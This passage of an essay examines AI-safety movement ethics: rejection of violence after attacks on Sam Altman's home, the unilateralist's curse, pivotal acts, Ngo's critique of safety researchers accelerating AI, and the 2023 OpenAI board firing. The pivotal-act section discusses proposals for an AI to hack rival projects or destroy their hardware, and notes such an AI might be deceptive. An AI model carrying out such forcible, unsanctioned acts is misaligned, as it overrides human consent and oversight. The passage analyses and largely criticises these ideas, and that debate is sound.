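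The most likely explanation is an ordinary fraud that utilitarian ideas made easier to excuse, though no court had to decide how much those ideas contributed. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky had said that he did not steal from banks to fund altruistic projects. A firm rule of that kind would have stopped a sincere utilitarian who was deceiving himself, but not a man who only pretended to have principles. To protect them from such a man, customers needed competent accountants and an independent board, which FTX lacked. Karnofsky wrote afterwards that he would now tone down the reassurance in his warning against maximisation.

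### Why people who expect catastrophe reject violence

People who fear extinction from AI sometimes hear that if they really believed in the danger, they would be bombing AI companies. *You can't trust violence*, an essay on LessWrong, answers this taunt. Its author had already phoned AI companies in 2025 to warn their security teams about a former leader of the protest group Stop AI, who had disappeared after hinting at violence against OpenAI.

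Someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home on 10 April 2026. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that someone also fired a gun at the house within three days, and that the authorities blamed the first attack on hatred of AI. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder over the petrol bomb. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that when he appeared in court in July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about his mental health. Such attacks also stem from grievances other than extinction. *A violent reaction to AI is bubbling* (Rinehart, 2026) mentions an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre and said that someone fired 13 shots at his home and left a note reading "No data centers."

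Groups that warn about extinction condemned the attack on Altman at once. The head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the group exists because everyone, including Altman and his family, deserves to be safe. PauseAI also had to account for 34 messages the suspect had posted on its public Discord server over about two years. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that none explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as ambiguous. PauseAI and Stop AI had opposed such violence, but the attack still drew attention to them, and Goldman's profile *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) describes them as "facing questions"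 about it.

The first moral reason against violence is that the person it would kill has a right not to be murdered. A second reason applies even to people who think a large enough benefit could override that right. At any time, many people are sincerely convinced that some group is about to cause a catastrophe, and most of them are mistaken. If certainty were enough to justify killing, there would be many murders for every catastrophe prevented. People who fear AI may be right, but their certainty does not show others that they are.

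Critics point out that some of the same people want governments to use force to uphold a ban on dangerous AI. Yudkowsky does, and he addresses the point in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. As a child he learned from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all taxation ultimately depends on a gun, since people who refuse to pay, and then refuse to go to jail, will get shot. Yudkowsky still thinks there is an important distinction between two "shapes" of violence. Unlike a stranger carrying a petrol bomb, a law states in advance what it forbids, so people can avoid the penalty by obeying, and they can challenge the law in court or vote to repeal it.

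Violence would probably also fail. If one executive were killed, others would continue building AI. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that attacks would shift attention from extinction to the crime, make martyrs of the victims and leave the wrong people making decisions at AI companies. Staff would unite defensively and treat colleagues who raised concerns as possible enemies. These are predictions, but they fit the experiments in which harmful protest reduced support for the movement behind it.

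Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* disputed the evidence that violence backfires. One argued that successful violent groups frighten people out of calling them violent, which opinion studies miss, and that academics are reluctant to publish the finding that violence works. Another replied that silencing critics is different from achieving one's goals. The first commenter may be right about the gaps in the research, in which case anyone who rejects violence only because studies suggest it backfires would have to reconsider. A constraint against killing doesn't depend on those findings, which is a good reason to have the constraint as well as the studies.

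Breaking the law without hurting anybody is a harder case. Stop AI has blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices, and *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* explains that the group's members planned to plead necessity, the defence that a person committed a crime in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists have tried the same defence with mixed results. Whatever a jury decides, these protesters, unlike Sidgwick's secret utilitarian, have broken a rule in public and let other people judge the reason.

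### Whom people trust

Keeping to moral constraints may also help people win trust. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, told American participants about two people who had considered whether to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a train from killing five others. One approved of pushing him and the other did not. In one experiment, 219 participants then played an imaginary trust game, in which they could give money to each person, the experimenter would multiply it, and the recipient would choose how much to return. Participants gave 63% of their money to the person who would not push the man and 40% to the person who would, and 80% preferred to play with the one who would not. Participants who would have pushed the man themselves gave both people about the same. FORRT's replication database entry, *Inference of trustworthiness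 from intuitive moral judgments*, records one later attempt to repeat the result, which succeeded.

In a conversation that Edge published as *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that a consequentialist might, in some circumstances, decide to break a rule in dealing with you.

Utilitarians accept harming some people to help others, which psychologists call instrumental harm, and care about everyone equally, which psychologists call impartial beneficence. Everett and colleagues (2018) began to study the two separately in *The costs of being consequentialist*. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021) tested both during the pandemic with nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries. Participants read about leaders who took a position on a real dispute. Three of the disputes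 involved instrumental harm, such as whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first. Two involved impartial beneficence, such as whether to send medicines wherever people needed them most or keep them for the leader's own country. Participants rated their trust in the leader on a seven-point scale and voted on which of two leaders should control a real donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of it.

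| Type of dispute | Trust in the utilitarian leader | Trust in the other leader | Probability of voting for the utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | 3.35 | 4.95 | 21% |
| Impartial beneficence | 4.51 | 3.98 | 50% |

Leaders who were willing to cause harm lost a lot of trust, while those who showed impartial concern gained a little. In the votes, impartial leaders had neither an advantage nor a disadvantage. The researchers excluded the votes of nearly half of the participants, who had failed a check on whether they understood the voting task.

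Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, offer a different explanation. They gave 930 Americans variations on a story in which a doctor can save hospital patients from a gas leak by venting the gas onto one soldier. Participants put more trust in people who agreed with them. Most would have vented the gas, so on average they trusted the utilitarians more. Utilitarians may have seemed untrustworthy in the footbridge case mainly because most people refuse to push the man. But the study used only one story, and Everett's team had found no preference for people who agreed with them among participants who would push the man, so the question remains open.

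None of these experiments involved AI or people who do not yet exist. They suggest that campaigners can talk about the welfare of strangers without frightening people, but will lose trust if they seem willing to sacrifice people for it, at least in cases where most of the public would refuse to do so.

### Rules, forecasts and virtues

People can also choose their rules for convenience. Readers of LessWrong argued about this in 2026, after Richard Ngo began publishing a critical history of the alignment field. One thought the right conduct had been obvious enough for a five-year-old: tell the truth, don't strategically hide your views, and don't speed up a technology you think is dangerous. Another answered that people who value integrity still disagree about what it requires. Some think honesty means never lying, while others think it means giving people an accurate impression of everything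 important. They also disagree about whether any moral rule forbids work that makes AI more capable. Someone who wants to do that work can therefore pick a version of integrity that allows it.

A third participant replied that this becomes harder once a community has settled on its rules, because a member who wants to drop one has to explain the change to everyone else. Forecasts are much easier to adjust for selfish reasons. Evidence about AI changes every month, so a consequentialist can decide that joining an AI company or speeding up chip production is now best, and can tell others, and even themselves, that a self-serving change of mind is a response to the news.

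This is a good argument for settling rules early, but bad rules are as hard to change as good ones. Another commenter noted that many opponents of utilitarianism in Bentham's time defended practices that now seem evil. Thomas Carlyle, for example, coined the phrase "the dismal science" for economics while arguing for slavery. A community is less likely to lock in bad rules if its fixed rules are few and concern things like lying, theft and killing, where people have had thousands of years to find out what happens without them.

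Ngo doubts that rules are enough for politics. In a 2024 talk to effective altruists in Boston, he divided the history of their movement and of AI safety into three periods. At first, members mainly developed ideas, and thinking freely about consequences helped. Then they began to found organisations and move large sums of money, and needed firm rules against lying and manipulation. Now they influence governments, and Ngo thinks they need virtues. A company that stays within clear legal and moral lines can do only limited damage with shady tactics, but politics has few clear lines, and a politician can do great harm without crossing any of them. He wants people who do the right things for the right reasons, because others will be willing to work with them. He would not give sensitive responsibilities to people driven by guilt or by a sense that they alone must save the world.

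As a warning, he cited the environmental movement, which he blamed for blocking nuclear power and so worsening climate change. He told the audience to take such claims only about 80% as seriously as he made them sound. Even so, the example does not fit his conclusion very well. Most opponents of nuclear power were sincere and many were brave, so they seem to have lacked knowledge more than good character. The virtue that would have helped them most was a willingness to admit they had been wrong. Outsiders also have difficulty judging who has the right reasons. Voters can find out whether a minister took a bribe, but they have to guess at her motives. Bankman-Fried persuaded many people that his were excellent.

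## Acting alone or with others' consent

People with good motives and firm moral rules can still do harm by going ahead when everyone else advises against it. Imagine that ten groups could each release a powerful AI system, and all want only what is best for the world. If nine decide that a release would do more harm than good but the tenth disagrees, the system comes out anyway. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

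### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose the release has a true value of −1, where 0 means it makes no difference, and each group's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A group acts if its estimate is above zero, which takes an error of more than +1. A single group would make this mistake 16% of the time. With ten independent groups, the chance that all of them hold back is about 18%, so at least one acts 82% of the time.

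None of these groups is selfish or biased towards acting. If they averaged their ten estimates, the average would be above zero less than once in a thousand times. But the highest estimate decides what happens and, as with the optimizer's curse, it is usually too high. Auction winners often pay too much for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. His rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

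The figure of 82% assumes that the groups make their errors independently. AI companies hire from one another and read the same research, so they probably share many mistakes. If all ten groups made exactly the same error, the chance of a release would fall to 16%. Commercial pressure raises the chance. If the hope of profit raised every estimate by 0.5, each group would act wrongly 31% of the time, and at least one of ten independent groups would do so 97.5% of the time.

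The curse also applies when any one participant can block something good. In Norse mythology, the god Baldr could return from the dead if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can similarly block a resolution. If a treaty to halt frontier AI were worth +1 and ten countries all had to ratify it, then with the same errors as before, at least one would wrongly refuse 82% of the time. The curse therefore gives lone objectors as much reason as lone enthusiasts to defer to the group.

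### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone in this position become less willing to act alone or to block others alone. The obvious first step is to share evidence and reasons. But discussion takes time, and honest people may still disagree afterward. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when scientists consider whether to publish a method for making a virus more contagious.

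A group that cannot talk to the others can still correct for the curse by assuming that it is the most optimistic. Its decision to act only makes a difference if everyone else has held back, and their restraint is evidence that its own estimate is too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious a group should be if the true values of such initiatives average zero with a standard deviation of 1. When two groups could act, each should do so only if its estimate is above 0.54, and when four could, only if it is above 1. Four groups that followed this rule would carry out about 9% of acts worth −1, instead of half, and would still carry out 94% of acts worth +1. In practice, few people know how many others face the same choice or how accurate anyone's estimates are, so they could follow the rule only roughly.

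Groups can also keep their own opinions but let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though hardly anyone would accept it. Bostrom and colleagues think following existing laws and institutions, or holding a vote, is more practical. A majority of the ten groups would approve the harmful release only about one time in 500. Biologists did something similar by consensus in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, the next February, where they agreed on guidelines.

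It is less clear who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the vote leaves out people who never developed the technology because they thought it too dangerous. A vote among frontier companies would exclude every researcher who declined to found one for that reason, as well as the billions of people who would live with the result. Bostrom and colleagues mention both difficulties without settling them. For Williams, leaving out the people who bear the risk would be a problem apart from any errors it caused, because nobody would have justified the decision to them.

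The most serious objection to this is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may be more likely to remember lone actors who did good than those who did harm, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also concede that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that takes the dissenters' side, observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. This is a fair warning, since any company could cite the curse against a whistleblower. But Ellsberg gave the public information it could use to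 decide about the war, whereas a company that releases a dangerous AI system makes the decision for everyone.

### Pivotal acts

Around 2020, some people who feared AI concluded that one group would have to act alone and on an enormous scale. They called this a pivotal act, a single intervention that stops anyone from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's best-known example was using an aligned AI to burn all GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI systems. He said he chose it to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

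Proponents of a pivotal act argue that artificial general intelligence could kill everyone unless its makers align it extremely carefully, and that if the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe version. They conclude that the first group should use its AI to shut the others down by force, for example by hacking their computers or destroying their hardware. Critch (2022) wrote in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that he had heard this argument from dozens of people and that at least a dozen had not been joking, though the leading companies did not seem to believe it.

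Critch more or less accepted the premises but not the conclusion, because the company would not have to do everything itself. Well before it built general intelligence, it would probably develop other surprising abilities. It could show these to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously, and they could then help with regulation.

Critch also thought that merely planning a pivotal act would do harm. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it, and its own staff would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Rivals would hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their safety and race harder. If the company gained the power it wanted, it would be under pressure to use that power before anyone could react, and the AI that carried out the attack might be deceptive. Critch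 objected to AI companies building a way to destroy the hardware of a runaway AI in an emergency, but not to humanity having one.

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed reaching the same safety through many smaller acts by many institutions. One possible result was an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with devices that would emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky responded by asking who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He suspected that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. These are good questions, and they apply to any scheme for worldwide control, including one that most governments have agreed to.

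Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected to making it shameful to discuss pivotal acts, because if one turned out to be necessary, people who had never dared to talk about it would have to improvise it in a hurry. He also pointed out that a cautious project can cause no harm itself and still leave the world in more danger. When American regulators held up Covid tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from bad tests but allowed much more from the lack of testing. A commenter on Critch's first post made the political version of this complaint, writing that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan."

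Much of this disagreement depends on how likely anything gentler is to work. In an invented example, a company plans a pivotal act that has a 20% chance of saving humanity if nothing else could. If something else could, the plan raises extinction risk by 3 percentage points because rivals hurry. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that nothing else would work should expect the plan to remove 2 points of risk and add 2.7, so it does more harm than good. Someone who puts that chance at 50% should expect the plan to remove 10 points and add only 1.5.

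The unilateralist's curse is a reason to distrust the higher figure. The company most likely to attempt a pivotal act would be the one with the least faith in governments and the most confidence in its own AI, and it could easily be wrong about both. Events since 2022 also give Critch some support. In Britain, incidents involving AI agents helped persuade ministers to take the danger seriously, much as he had expected demonstrations to do. But Burnham did not propose a ban, so Critch's critics can reply that persuasion has not yet achieved enough.

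Another commenter on Critch's first post described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would not need anyone's support, someone with unlimited political power would not need the superintelligence, and everyone else needs some of each ability. This is a practical reason to seek consent, because a group with more political support can rely on a weaker AI, which is easier to align and test.

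### Why people resist a movement that gathers power

Seeking influence can provoke a backlash, as Ngo warned in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whether or not its members want power for its own sake. For example, it recruits students, gives jobs and grants to people who share its worries, and tries to keep some research secret. Ngo thought it sought power in this way more than most advocacy groups, partly because consequentialists who work backwards from a goal find power useful for almost anything, and partly because many members believed that the rest of the world would not act until it was too late.

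Ngo thought society was sensible to resist such groups whatever their motives, because people who want power often invent good reasons for wanting it. Outsiders who cannot check those reasons can still see who is gaining power. He thought this resistance led to some of the criticism of billionaire philanthropy and of companies that keep their models private, and to the rise of a movement to speed up open-source AI.

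He recommended legitimacy and competence because he expected the struggles to get harder as AI became more important and attracted people who are extremely good at winning them. He thought that as the danger became more obvious, it would matter less whether officials had worried about AI early and more whether they could respond sensibly to a confusing crisis. The reviewer who accused him of underrating polarisation has a point, since a competent official who sees the danger may still vote with their party.

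Ngo later added what he thought might be the most important practical lesson. People who believe it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well, or to find a plan sufficient for that, are drawn into controlling everyone who might spoil the plan. Others resist, which makes the planners more worried and more controlling. He advised them to make contributions that improve the odds if the wider world cooperates. This advice is compatible with utilitarianism, because an act that raises humanity's chance of survival from 60% to 61% is worth the same whether or not it belongs to a plan that guarantees success. People who are sure the world won't cooperate will find the advice hardest to accept, and that belief is also the usual reason for defending pivotal acts.

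### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled its business. Its charter, quoted in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), declared that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Five days later, Altman was set to return, and all four except D'Angelo were leaving the board.

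Many people assumed that the directors were trying to stop a dangerous AI system. Toner soon denied this, and Fortune (2023) reported her explanation that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, agreed. According to OpenAI's summary, concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances did not lead to the dismissal. The directors were trying to protect their ability to supervise the company, without which they could not put its mission ahead of profit. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that Toner said the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter.

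More details came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its original purpose went to trial. Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) reports that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever had spent a year gathering evidence, and The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) quotes his view that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AI. Altman told the court there had been misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

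Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, gave the evidence that bears most directly on safety. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that she testified Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Murati now runs another AI company, but she was under oath and had helped bring Altman back in 2023, so it is hard to dismiss her as an enemy. The directors' concern about honesty therefore had some connection to safety. KTVU's *Live updates* recorded that the jury sided with Altman and the judge threw out Musk's claims, but the court was not deciding whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

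The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but very little support. Fortune noted at the time that they did not consult the company's largest investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report on a talk that Murati gave that June. The directors had made Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her when she tried to bring Altman back. She said in the talk that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted. Sutskever himself signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and Fortune (2026) reported that he said he was trying to save the company from destruction. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise OpenAI. They had hurried, warned none of the key people and given Altman no chance to respond. WilmerHale also concluded that they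 had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

The directors had a reason for secrecy, since seeking wide support would have warned Altman. Sutskever had sent his 52-page memo only to the independent directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of October 2025, he explains that if Altman had learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". But the directors did not need everyone's support in advance, and they could have published their evidence as soon as they had voted. Sutskever said he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman, so the directors could at least have found out whether she would stand by the decision. Toner later said that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own choice could decide it. The directors also gave the staff little more than a short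 statement to weigh against a chief executive they knew. Better evidence might not have persuaded the staff, since they also had money and jobs at stake.

In one respect the directors did what Bostrom and colleagues recommend, since they decided by majority vote within an institution that had authority over the question. That procedure protects against one person's mistaken estimate, but it can't make other people accept the result. A realist in Rochau's tradition would have asked beforehand what the staff and investors could do if they rejected the decision. A competent utilitarian would have asked too, because a dismissal that lasts five days does little for humanity and may lead to the board losing its most independent members.

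### Who can now stop OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its investors' interests against a public mission. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). According to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, special shares would let the Foundation keep this control even if it sold its stake. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026, and the Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

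These powers are strong on paper, but the people who hold them have mixed loyalties. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to overrule them. The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), and a halt that hurt the company would reduce the value of the charity's stake. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the new terms protect the mission better than earlier proposals would have, but told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

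The directors in 2023 also had all the legal power they needed. If the safety committee ordered a halt, it would face staff and investors with even more to lose than in 2023. It could improve its chances by announcing now which test results would lead it to stop a release, so that people could debate the rule and perhaps accept it before it caused them any loss.

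## Whether to work at the companies building AI

In 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision by threatening to leave, so the people who train AI models clearly have some power over their employers. Anyone who fears AI and is good at building it has to decide whether to work at one of these companies. The usual argument for joining is that the company will otherwise hire somebody else to do the same work. It also holds that a careful person in the job is better than a careless one, and that insiders can influence decisions that outsiders only read about afterwards. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) blames this kind of reasoning for much of the race to build advanced AI. He worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, and several people who replied to him have also worked at such companies.

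### When everyone expects a substitute

Suppose a company offers jobs to 100 researchers who fear AI. Each expects that a substitute would do 95% of their work, and so feels responsible for only 5% of it. Together they feel responsible for the work of five people. But if only 20 substitutes exist and all 100 researchers turn the job down, the substitutes do the work of 19 researchers (20 × 0.95) and the company loses the work of the other 81.

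All of the 100 may have calculated correctly, since one refusal does deprive the company of only a twentieth of a researcher if nearly everyone else joins. This is true of each of the first 20 refusals, but every later one deprives the company of a whole researcher. The right estimate therefore depends on what the others do, and they are all making the same estimate. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that 20 or more have already refused should expect her own refusal to reduce the company's staff by 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145 of a researcher, nearly three times her first estimate.

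A substitute usually has to leave another job. If she comes from a rival AI company, she leaves a vacancy there, and the industry is one researcher short unless the chain of replacements eventually brings in someone new. Most programmers are probably easy for the industry to replace, but the few who know how to train the largest models are not.

Ngo's main example is ChatGPT. He doesn't clearly remember how the team justified launching it in November 2022, but he expects they thought someone else would do it if they didn't. The companies most likely to do so were DeepMind and Anthropic, where people worried about alignment were building similar systems and making the same excuse. According to Amodei, Anthropic already had a usable chatbot and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. If so, at least one of those two companies had chosen not to launch.

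### What a careful person adds

Being replaceable reduces the good a person does by joining as well as the harm. One commenter on Ngo's essay complained of "accounting fraud" by people who discount only the harm. Suppose a researcher's work adds 1 unit of safety but also speeds up dangerous systems, which does 1.5 units of harm. If a substitute would do 95% of both, the net effect of her joining is 0.05 × 1 − 0.05 × 1.5 = −0.025, so she does slightly more harm than good. If she counts the whole benefit but only 5% of the harm, she gets 1 − 0.075 = 0.925 and wrongly concludes that joining does much more good than harm.

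It is fair to count the harm and the good of taking a job differently if the person hired instead would do the harmful part and skip the careful part. This is less plausible at a company that already attracts people worried about AI risk. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly), wrote in reply to Ngo that Anthropic already has many safety-minded staff working on capabilities, so one more has little influence. He also noted that companies can often assign researchers with no special concern for safety to alignment work that improves their products. Researchers who study dangers that customers never notice are harder to replace, because companies have little commercial reason to pay for that work.

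### Influence in both directions

Insiders have sometimes changed how a company behaves. Someone who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 recalled that the company guided researchers to answer questions about extinction by dismissing such talk as science-fiction alarmism and saying that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design. After months of argument inside the company, staff could acknowledge the risk more freely and the safety team could publish more about it.

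Companies also gain credibility from the people they hire. Christiano was among the most respected thinkers on alignment, and Ngo understands that Christiano argued inside OpenAI against scaling up its language models, but the company went ahead. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there, so outsiders took his presence as a reason to trust a strategy he had opposed. Ngo admits that he did no better himself, having once voted down a post on the community's failure to criticise AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

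Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, described how money and status change what people believe until the well-paid choice seems harmless or even helpful. People rarely decide to risk everyone's lives for a salary, and cleverer people only find more sophisticated justifications. This is one reason Buterin distrusts anyone who claims to do more good from inside an AI company.

Marks thinks joining a company to gain political leverage is now a weak plan. He expects staff to lose influence quickly as AI takes over more of the research. In his experience, Anthropic's leaders respond to good arguments, so evidence has mattered more than pressure. He adds that if they had tricked him about this, they would probably trick a newcomer too.

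### How alignment research became AI research

Ngo argues that the alignment field did roughly the reverse of its stated plan, which was to make AI safer faster than it made AI more capable. In the late 2010s Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, such as having AIs debate each other. They began with a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. This was supposed to lead to more principled methods, which Ngo thinks mostly never came. But it turned programs that continue text into assistants that people wanted to use.

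Other projects also had safety justifications. Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed to train much larger language models, partly because he thought people needed a strong model to discuss human values with. He led the effort that trained GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. John Schulman's WebGPT let a model browse the internet, on the theory that being able to look things up would make it more honest. A researcher on the team told Ngo that ChatGPT was "WebGPT minus the Web". Another former colleague commented that they had argued at the time that the honesty theory was obviously poor.

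The same ideas then spread to OpenAI's rivals. DeepMind's leaders doubted that language alone could lead to general intelligence until Irving arrived from OpenAI, and in 2020 he helped start the company's first large language model. He later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected the method to fail but came to think that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". In its first paper, Anthropic presented its work on a general-purpose assistant as a direct attempt to solve the alignment problem. Ngo finds this absurd because the company was building the system it then had to make safe.

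He calls the pattern pessimization, a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He isn't sure that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, since he doesn't trust himself to add up consequences on that scale. He concludes that people who pessimize shouldn't be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that won't hold them to account.

Ngo calls one cause of pessimization "jumping down the slippery slope". People decide an outcome is inevitable, conclude that contributing to it hardly matters, and end up as one of the main forces bringing it about. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that someone other than Google had better do it first. OpenAI followed, and later Anthropic, whose founders had worked at OpenAI. Altman may simply have seen an opportunity, as one reader objected, but the argument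 still helped recruit people who sincerely feared AI.

Some of this history relies on Ngo's memory and on private conversations. He also accused Amodei of refusing to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size, but withdrew the claim after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano has defended his work on human feedback, arguing that it mattered little to ChatGPT, which would have had a very similar effect if it had learned only by imitating good conversations. Ngo responds with a 2022 OpenAI result in which raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that had only learned to imitate. He also points to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which was not trained this way and produced bizarre replies.

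Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, thinks the comparison exaggerates the method's benefit, because the small model had been trained to please those raters. Ngo accepts that the true figure could be much lower, but still finds it suspicious that a defence of the method left the result out. Marks agrees with Christiano that researchers had to try the simple method first, because otherwise they could not tell whether a more elaborate one added anything. Yudkowsky, usually a severe critic, praised a follow-up paper for measuring how the method fails when a company pushes it too far. This made Ngo a little more willing to call the work a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

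Christiano also had a more general argument, which many others used. If companies neglect one ingredient of AI while others accumulate, they create an overhang, an unused stock that a later project could exploit all at once, so slow progress now could lead to a sudden jump later. Suppose that if companies push ahead, AI becomes worrying in 2026 and dangerous in 2030. If they hold back while chips keep improving, it becomes worrying in 2030 and dangerous in 2032. Pushing ahead brings the danger two years sooner but gives people four years to study worrying systems before they become dangerous, instead of two. If most useful safety research requires such systems, the extra research time could justify the earlier danger.

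Ngo complains that people applied the argument to whatever they already wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would limit progress later. Some wanted more spending, others better algorithms, and others more visas for researchers. If they all succeed, little will be left to slow progress. Altman had told Ngo that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang of computing power. Ngo then heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

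A defender replied that self-improving AI would still develop more slowly if it arrived while chips were scarce. That is correct, but another reader thought self-improving AI was more likely to arrive during the present boom in chip building, in which case the timing was about as bad as possible. Marks, who defends much of the same research, called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

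### What would have happened without them

The hardest objection for Ngo to answer is that nobody knows how AI would have developed if safety researchers had stayed away. Google, Facebook and many universities were working on it regardless. One commenter estimated that the researchers' absence would have delayed AI by two to four years at most. Another thought that AI would have arrived somewhat later, built by people who never mention extinction, and that campaigners would have been unable to quote the heads of AI companies in support of their case.

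Marks accepts that he would probably have made the same choices as Christiano, and says that he should change course if those choices made things worse. He isn't convinced that they did, because today's systems could do much more damage than they do, and they write out much of their reasoning in language that people can monitor. Ngo attributes most of this to luck. Another commenter argues that a company that cannot control a model cannot sell it or raise money for the next one. By that reasoning, alignment research removed one of the main obstacles to building more powerful AI.

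Ngo's answer to the missing comparison is that such comparisons are so hard to make that people can always find one that suits them. He would therefore treat appeals to them as rationalisation unless the speaker has shown unusual integrity. This is a good reason to distrust a researcher who says that joining did more good than harm, but it narrows Ngo's claim because it is an equally good reason to doubt anyone who says that staying away would have been better.

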